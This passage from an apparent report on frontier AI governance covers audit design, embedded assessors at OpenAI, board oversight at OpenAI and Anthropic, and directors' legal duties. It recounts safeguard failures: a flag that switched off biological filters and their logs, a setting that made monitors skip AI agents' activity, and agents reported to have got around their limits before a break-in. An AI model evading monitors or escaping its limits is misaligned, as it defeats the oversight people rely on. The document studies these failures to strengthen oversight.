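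The head of audit then picks the controls that most need checking and puts them in a plan, usually for the next 12 months. The board or one of its committees approves the plan. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, auditors spend 100 days on the hacking tests, 100 on the filters and 80 on the company's response to incidents.

Auditors check whether each control would work if everyone followed it, and whether people do follow it. Suppose Larkfield requires the risk officer's signature before any update reaches customers. The auditor reads the rule and finds it sound, then takes 12 updates from the past year and compares the time of each signature with the time of release. Two of the updates were released before they were signed. Both may have been safe, but the control failed. Finding no violations would have been weaker evidence that the control works, because if one update in ten is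 released without a signature, a sample of 12 will miss the problem about three times in ten.

The auditors write up a problem as a finding, with a rating, its likely effect and a recommended remedy. Management replies, and a named person takes responsibility for fixing it by a set date. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes its conversation logs before anyone can investigate an incident. The auditors rate this "medium" and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. The report goes to management and the board, and the auditors later ask for evidence that the fix was made.

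Auditors must also state how sure they are of their conclusions. They can give "reasonable assurance" if they have enough evidence, but only "limited assurance" if the company withheld records or they did less work. The board should rely less on a report that gives only limited assurance.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett expects internal audit to have three benefits at a frontier AI developer. Auditors could find risk practices that don't work. They could give the board a more accurate view of current risk than executives do. They could also hear concerns from whistleblowers who don't want to complain to the people who made the decision.

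He also sees limits to auditing. It adds friction, and much of the burden falls on the engineers and safety staff who have to answer questions and produce records. Senior managers can capture even auditors who report to the board, because the auditors depend on their cooperation every day. An audit's success also depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

In a survey that Schuett and others published in 2023, 86% of 51 expert respondents agreed with him that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team, though hardly any such companies had tried it. Two years later, SaferAI assessed twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit, so agreement among experts had not led to many written commitments.

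There is also little direct evidence. Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and fewer frauds, and one study finding that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. These findings may only reflect that well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He found no study of the benefits at frontier AI developers, so the argument relies mostly on the low cost of trying an established practice.

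### Four choices in setting up an audit team

Gomez and colleagues work through what a developer has to decide, beginning with what the auditors examine. They distinguish three levels:

| Level | A question at Larkfield | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the virus filter stop people who use the newest attacks? | Fast, because attackers keep finding new methods | High |
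| System | Does every conversation pass through the filter, and does anyone read the alerts? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the risk officer see the evidence before signing? | Slowest | Low |

The cheap audits are also the easiest for an unsafe company to pass. Before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures that would have satisfied an auditor who read only the documents, but it left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers used it. Gomez and colleagues also assume that governance rarely changes, which looks doubtful for AI companies. For example, Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026.

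In choosing between employees and an outside firm to do the review, a company has to weigh knowledge of the company against credibility outside it. Employees know how the work is really done and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to confidential information to do the job well, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice.

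Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with a head of audit employed by the company who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The head of audit can keep the most sensitive material in-house and let the specialists work from verified answers. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, relying mostly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. That protects secrets, but the reviewer depends on the answers being true. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British online bank Monzo did. It outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

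The third choice is how often to audit. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three generations could be released between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep the findings current but take safety staff away from their work. A company can instead add short reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, or use software to test some controls continuously. The software is expensive to build, and somebody has to check it too. Updating the audit plan takes much less work than carrying out more audits, since it mainly requires the head of audit's time, and Gomez and colleagues would do it at least every few months.

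The hardest choice is how much secret information to let auditors see. Under the IIA's standards, auditors should be able to see whatever they need, but wider access to a model's weights makes theft more likely, and a thief could use the model without any filter. Organisation charts and policies are fairly harmless to share, but they show only what the company intends. Technical documents show how a control should work, but could help an attacker get around it. Interviews and incident records show what people actually do. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but only audits of the work itself revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

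Direct access to models and logs provides the strongest evidence but carries the most risk. A company can reduce the risk by having auditors work on its machines, recording what they open, and ending access after a fixed time. OpenAI took this approach when it gave Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the written reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. METR needed much less access to review how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous retraining. It used documents about the method and had no access to the weights, which was enough to criticise the method but not to confirm the results.

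### The missing filters as an audit case

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological-weapons filters, the kind of fault that auditors look for and release reviewers tend to miss. According to The Next Web, a software flag meant only for internal use let contractors have about 133 million unfiltered exchanges with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic accepts that someone planning a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

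Several sensible checks would have missed the problem. Testers could have attacked the filter for months without learning that it was switched off elsewhere. An auditor sampling the safety logs would have found nothing, because the flag also kept these conversations out of the logs. Someone could have confirmed that all the right executives had signed the February 2026 Risk Report and still not found the problem.

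A coverage test would have shown that the filter was not checking the contractors' platforms. In this test, the auditor lists every route by which a person can reach the model, tries each one with a harmless phrase that the filter should block, and checks that the filter blocks it and the log records it. The platforms' raw transcripts still existed, so an auditor could also have compared their number, on average about 400,000 a day, with the number the filter had checked, which was zero.

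The hard part is listing the routes. An auditor who started from the company's own list of risks would probably have left these platforms out, as Anthropic did. Records that other departments keep for other reasons are a better starting point. A company with about 50,000 people working through vendors has contracts and invoices for them, and an auditor who asked what those people did would soon have found the platforms.

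How early the test found the gap would have depended on the schedule. If the contractors' traffic was steady, the results would have been roughly these:

| Schedule of the coverage test | Latest discovery | Unfiltered exchanges by then |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic count every day | The next day, in May 2025 | 0.4 million |
| One review within eight weeks of the filters' introduction | July 2025 | 22 million |
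| Every quarter | August 2025 | 36 million |
| Every year | May 2026 | All 133 million |

A yearly audit could have taken place a month after Anthropic found the problem itself. A daily count looks best here because it takes little effort to run once built, and because a switched-off filter produces an obvious difference between the two numbers. It would not detect a filter that runs everywhere but works badly.

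An auditor would rate this finding as serious even though Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, because that outcome depended on luck rather than a control. Besides removing the flag, Anthropic should ensure that no single setting can switch off both a safeguard and its records, and that any exemption needs approval from outside the team that wants it and expires after a set time. The auditor would then rerun the test and look for similar flags elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

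The same platforms had another problem. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. An auditor who visited the platforms in 2025 might have asked who could obtain keys, but that question is easier to think of in hindsight, and the flaw may not have existed yet.

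### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's roughly yearly outside review is a compliance review, which can catch a missed deadline or a missing approval. It would probably have missed the filter gap, since a company can follow every required step and still write a Risk Report that leaves out a source of risk.

The policy bans financial and personal ties for reviewers of the Risk Reports. This removes some conflicts of interest but doesn't widen what a compliance reviewer checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but it had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web.

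Outsiders find more when they can work on the company's systems. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, its evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify the activity of its own AI agents, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw closely resembles the contractor flag, because in both cases one setting reduced or removed safety monitoring of some traffic. An evaluator testing the model from outside would have had little chance of finding either.

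METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside assessment depends on time and access. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had six days on site in July and August. Their researchers could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described as often wrong or overconfident. Being on site still helped, because the researchers could ask for a fuller set of transcripts when the first turned out to have gaps.

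Companies have understandable reasons to limit this access. An assessor may overhear confidential information and later work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues add a legal risk, citing a court that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, a company can refuse assessors and so avoid creating evidence that people can use against it in court.

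### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors with employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same. Negotiations over the terms were already difficult. OpenAI published seven principles for assessors that month, including time to fix problems before publication (summarised in Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

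OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
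| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. They can read models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents, and can request more. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

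Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was such a model. A finding about a similar model would not reach the public, but it would reach the Safety and Security Committee, which gets the unredacted report. The committee oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access to it.

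If an employee tells Apollo Research that, for example, a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI attests to it (formally states that it is true) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

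The attestation rule is meant to keep assessors from publishing gossip as fact, which is sensible. But it also gives OpenAI a say over some of the most useful evidence, because employees often know about failures that nobody wrote down. If an assessor noted that OpenAI had refused to attest to something, readers would learn that there was a dispute but not what it was about.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a former assessor may not take certain jobs. A cooling-off period can protect the company's secrets by keeping former assessors from joining a rival. It can also protect the public by keeping them from joining the company they assessed, since an assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Charnock and colleagues note that American law imposes a one-year ban of this second kind on certain senior bank examiners,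 who may not take paid work from a bank they examined.

### Why critics say this falls short

The main complaint is that the assessors did not get the access Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something awkward to report is likely to keep quiet.

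Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company decides much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

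OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a longer study with broader access in early 2027. The November agreements seem to be a real improvement on six days of access after an accident, but much less than the September promise. thezvi takes roughly this view, and adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking that is the core of an auditor's job, so the agreements don't replace an audit.

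Charnock and colleagues suggest stricter terms. Assessors would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would have to give them any information they asked for, or a specific reason for refusing. It would then publish a plan for acting on their recommendations and report on its progress.

Other critics doubt the independence of the assessors themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's check on employment overlooks recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. These gaps do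 not show that any assessor is biased, but large offers do happen in this industry. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with the influence a company has by controlling future access. An assessor who takes no money from OpenAI still needs its permission to come back, and Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027. A harsh report in January could put that access at risk, or the assessor could fear that it would. OpenAI could reduce the pressure by having the Safety and Security Committee choose the assessors and guarantee their access for several years, so the managers whose work they examine could not refuse to invite them back.

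## What boards oversee and what they can see

Internal auditors report to the board of directors, and Transluce can take its disputes with OpenAI to a board-level committee. Access to the board helps only if directors can act on what they hear. Directors have more legal power over a company than any of its reviewers do, but most work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they oversee.

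### What a board can do about a release

Executives can launch a product without asking the board unless the board requires them to ask. Larkfield's directors hired the chief executive to run the company, and the chief executive can release the new model on 14 May without telling them.

The directors could decide in advance to forbid any release while tests cannot rule out a rise of more than 10 percentage points in a novice's chance of success. The limit has to be this specific, because a general statement that Larkfield takes biological risk seriously would not block any release. Under this limit, the volunteer trial's results would block the launch, since the true rise could plausibly be as large as 50 points. The directors would not have to interpret the trial themselves, because they would have decided months earlier how much risk to accept.

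Boards could also keep the final decision on some launches. But directors who approve a launch share responsibility for it, and may be less willing to criticise it when auditors review it later. A power to delay launches creates less of this problem, because directors use it only when something seems wrong.

A board's strongest power is to hire and dismiss the chief executive, but that power is poorly suited to settling a disagreement over a five-week trial. The chief executive knows that a dismissal nine days before a launch may drive away customers, investors and staff.

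All of these powers depend on information. If everyone tells the directors that the filter is 93% effective, they have no reason to delay a deployment. They therefore need some reports that management has not screened, for instance from the chief risk officer and the head of audit in meetings that the chief executive does not attend.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. The committee had 90 days to produce its first recommendations, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Two safety leaders, Jan Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had left the company earlier that month. Fortune (2024) noted that Leike's criticisms could draw scrutiny to Altman's place on the committee. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department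 at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

The SSC got a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, several of which concern the SSC:

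- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
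- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

The SSC has much more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can reject. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models were involved or what worried the committee, and the testimony does not show what would happen if Altman refused.

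The most detailed criticism comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. In their September report, they accept that the SSC can delay releases but doubt that it has the means to oversee OpenAI closely. All the committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but there was no public evidence that it had hired anyone to help the committee.

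The campaign also objects to how much the two boards overlap. At the time of its report, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the agreements offer stronger protection than earlier proposals did, but that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

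Another complaint is that the contract giving the SSC its right of approval is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". They cannot tell, for example, whether restarting the hacking tests on 7 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face break-in, needed the committee's approval. It is also unclear whether anyone had told the committee that agents were getting around their limits in May and June. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but that work began after the harm.

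OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report directly, though it soon addressed one of its complaints. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the American government, to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he seems to be the second Foundation-only director that the agreements required by late October. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

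The campaign also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as testifying that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, so the remark is weak evidence of how he sees the SSC. The lack of such staff is a stronger complaint, because without them the committee probably depends on OpenAI's managers to tell it which risks to worry about.

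### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number of directors they elect was to grow over time. In late 2023, the trust had chosen one of the five directors. According to the business ethicist Kingston, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

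That majority later became less secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seven board seats as they stood on 7 October 2026. The trust could fill four but had left one vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and an investors' representative. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's three appointees would have lost a vote in which the other three directors opposed them.

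Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, under the amended prospectus, the seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and ordinary shareholders have the rest. The founders' votes therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to spend less on safety, but also makes it harder for investors to restrain the founders if they think the founders are being reckless.

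thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, according to loops, so outsiders cannot check all the terms on which somebody could dismantle it.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee. It also covers stock exchanges' exemption of controlled companies from some rules on independent directors. Neither fact shows who decides on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who discussed the prospectus with Stokel-Walker, had not seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a decision.

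Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the trust normally see a Risk Report only after executives have approved it. Their own approval is required only if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, so one of the two executives seeking approval may also decide whether they need it.

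The trust has more control over outside review. It can request a public or private review of any part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects. The trust or the board can also declare that a published report leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge it. Anthropic must then get an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

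Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. A company spokesperson told TheWrap this in 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do so. Existing trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

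| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it reviews the risk | Before major releases | Usually after executives have approved the Risk Report | Usually after executives have approved the Risk Report |
| Power to stop a release | Can halt any release on safety grounds | Must approve the Risk Report if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Must approve the Risk Report if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
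| Power over the chief executive | None directly; the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors | Can dismiss the chief executive, as boards normally can | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

Founders also control some older technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, so neither board can easily overrule its founders. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Its board has given oversight of responsible AI to a committee that also covers environmental and social policy.

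### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff and investors protested, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. The dispute is the best-documented case of an AI company's board having the power to act but not trusting the information it had.

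Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the board could not know how well those processes worked or what to change.

One of those processes was a deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which the directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman told them the joint safety board had approved all three, but Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

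Around the same time, according to Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors heard about this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports a dispute about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model could skip the joint board's review. OpenAI's top lawyer told her that he had not said that.

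Altman has said that he disagrees very significantly with Toner's recollection. Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected her claims too. They pointed out that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On that view, the launch was too small to need the board's attention, and nobody foresaw how popular it would become. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

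That finding is compatible with much of Toner's account. She complained that the board could not rely on what it heard about safety, more than that a particular model was dangerous. The reply about ChatGPT is fair, but it does not explain the missing approvals. However, most of the account comes from people who were in conflict with Altman, and even if he was wrong about the three approvals, he may have been mistaken rather than dishonest.

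Short of dismissal, the directors could have had the joint safety board send every approval and refusal straight to them, and barred the release of any model or major addition until they had the record. An honest chief executive would have lost almost nothing, and the directors would have known about the other two additions before the meeting.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel that week whether the same thing could happen there, and that he said it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, told TheWrap she thought it could. Having a separate group choose the directors may make a sudden dismissal less likely, but it doesn't make the directors better informed.

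### The legal duty of oversight

OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. It dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors can breach it by failing to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's central risks, or by having such a system and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

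Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Proving carelessness or a terrible outcome is not enough. The judge in the Caremark case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, and for two decades judges dismissed most such claims early.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue Blue Bell's directors for failing to oversee food safety. Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received several reports of contamination over the previous years, but the board's minutes didn't show that anyone had passed them on. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about what managers had to report. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations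 and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court replied that this showed only what managers did, and that directors had to make their own effort to stay informed about a "mission critical" risk.

In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the directors. Management sent updates when it chose to, mostly about production and profit. After the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem and did not ask whether the aircraft should keep flying. The judge held that the complaint, if true, described both kinds of breach.

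Neither case produced a verdict. The judges were deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so they had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault, and their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

The SolarWinds case shows how little directors may need to do to avoid liability. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into the company's software and used it to reach many of its customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but apparently did not discuss it for about two years before the attack. A judge dismissed the claim against the directors in 2022. The committees existed, and their poor reporting to the board was not evidence of bad faith. The directors had also not allowed the company to break any law, and Delaware judges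 are reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that don't involve breaking the law. That reluctance could also protect directors at AI companies, because many AI safety promises are still voluntary, but it will protect them less as governments turn those promises into law.

A frontier developer's board could hardly deny that the danger of its models is mission critical. Under the Delaware cases, the board should at least assign a committee to oversee that danger, discuss it on a regular schedule, write down what managers must report and when, and record its own response. If Larkfield's directors did all this and then approved a dangerous model after an honest discussion, they would almost certainly not be liable.

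The duty also gives directors some incentive to prefer vague reports. They can knowingly ignore a warning only if they receive it, so a vague summary protects them as well as the managers who wrote it. *Marchand* limits this incentive by making the absence of a reporting system a breach in itself. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's limits it further by holding that executives have their own duty of oversight and must report serious warnings upwards. But a system that reliably delivers bland reports could still satisfy the directors' duty.

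The people most at risk from an AI model get little from these lawsuits. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, for harm to the company, and any money recovered goes to the company. A family that lost someone to a virus made with Larkfield's model would need a different kind of claim.

### What a useful board report contains

Directors need a document short enough to read and specific enough to argue with. Larkfield's managers and its chief risk officer might describe the same launch like this:

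| Management's summary | Chief risk officer's version |
|---|---|
| The biology trial found no statistically significant effect. | Eleven of 20 volunteers finished with the model and 7 of 20 without it. The model's search tool was broken. A repeat would take five weeks. |
| The virus filter is 93% effective, with improvements under way. | Four of 60 attacks succeeded. Engineers blocked those four prompts and have not tried new ones. |
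| The safety review is complete. | I asked for a delay on 6 May. The product lead disagreed, and the reasons of both sides are attached. |
| Internal use has gone smoothly. | Engineers have used the model since March. Nobody reviewed that use beforehand. |

Only the statements on the right give a director something to ask about, even if every statement on the left is true. The second version includes the raw numbers, the known faults in the tests, what it would take to learn more, and the disagreement in each side's own words. It should also state what the board has to decide and by when, or the directors may note it without making a decision.

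Every report to the board, even when no launch is near, should include each case in which an executive overruled a reviewer, each launch that went ahead before sign-off, and each safeguard that someone switched off, with the reason. It should also cover incidents that nearly caused harm and any change to a threshold or definition since the last report, since a risk could otherwise stay rated "low" only because the definition of "low" had changed.

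Anthropic's Risk Reports meet part of this standard, since they must cover some past decisions to use a model internally and whether they still look reasonable. But a report every three to six months is too slow for a warning like the one OpenAI's staff had on 27 June 2026, so a board also needs a rule for urgent news. Larkfield's rule could require the chief risk officer to call the committee's chair within 24 hours if a model gets out of its test environment, even if no one yet thinks it matters.

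### Can part-time directors judge the evidence?

One objection is that directors cannot judge this material. If Larkfield's risk committee meets six times a year for three hours and spends a third of that time on its models, it has six hours a year for questions that specialists argue about for months. A director who has run a bank may not know what it means for a model to detect that it is being tested. Such a director will probably either agree with a confident chief scientist or demand a delay to be safe, and neither response adds much.

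The objection is strongest for the hardest judgements. No board could settle in an afternoon whether Anthropic is right that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. But directors can decide how much doubt the company should tolerate and whether those who want to deploy must prove their case. These are questions about values, on which the chief scientist has no special authority.

Many important failures were simple enough for a director to find by asking. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that two of three approvals were missing, which required no understanding of GPT-4. A director could also have asked OpenAI in early July what had changed since the agents last got out, or asked Anthropic which users its biological filters did not cover. Kolter's testimony suggests that such requests have some force, since asking for more data delayed several models.

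Boards can also recruit people who understand the evidence. Kolter and Christiano both do, and Boeing had to add an aviation expert to its board after its settlement. But the other members may then stop asking questions and leave the oversight to the expert. Few people have this expertise, and some have served more than one company. TheWrap listed Christiano as a member of Anthropic's trust in 2023, so he has helped oversee two leading rivals.

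Staff would probably help more than another expert director. Larkfield's committee could employ two analysts who work only for it and can read the transcripts and question engineers. They would read the full evidence before each launch and bring the directors the two or three disputes that most need a decision. Two salaries are a small expense for a company that estimates a five-week delay costs $10 million. The committee should hire the analysts itself, because if the chief executive chooses them, the directors will get another report filtered by management.

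## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Almost everything described so far is optional for an AI company. Larkfield's directors could hire their own analysts or rely on the chief executive's summaries. Two voluntary documents and two state laws now limit that choice.

| | Status | Enforcer | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | None | None |
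| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act, which began on 2 August 2025 | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law in force from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

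### The White House Accord, layer by layer

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not. The text is about a page long, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, which roughly match the three lines and the board above them:

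| Layer | Nearest equivalent | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment | First line | How much risk is too much |
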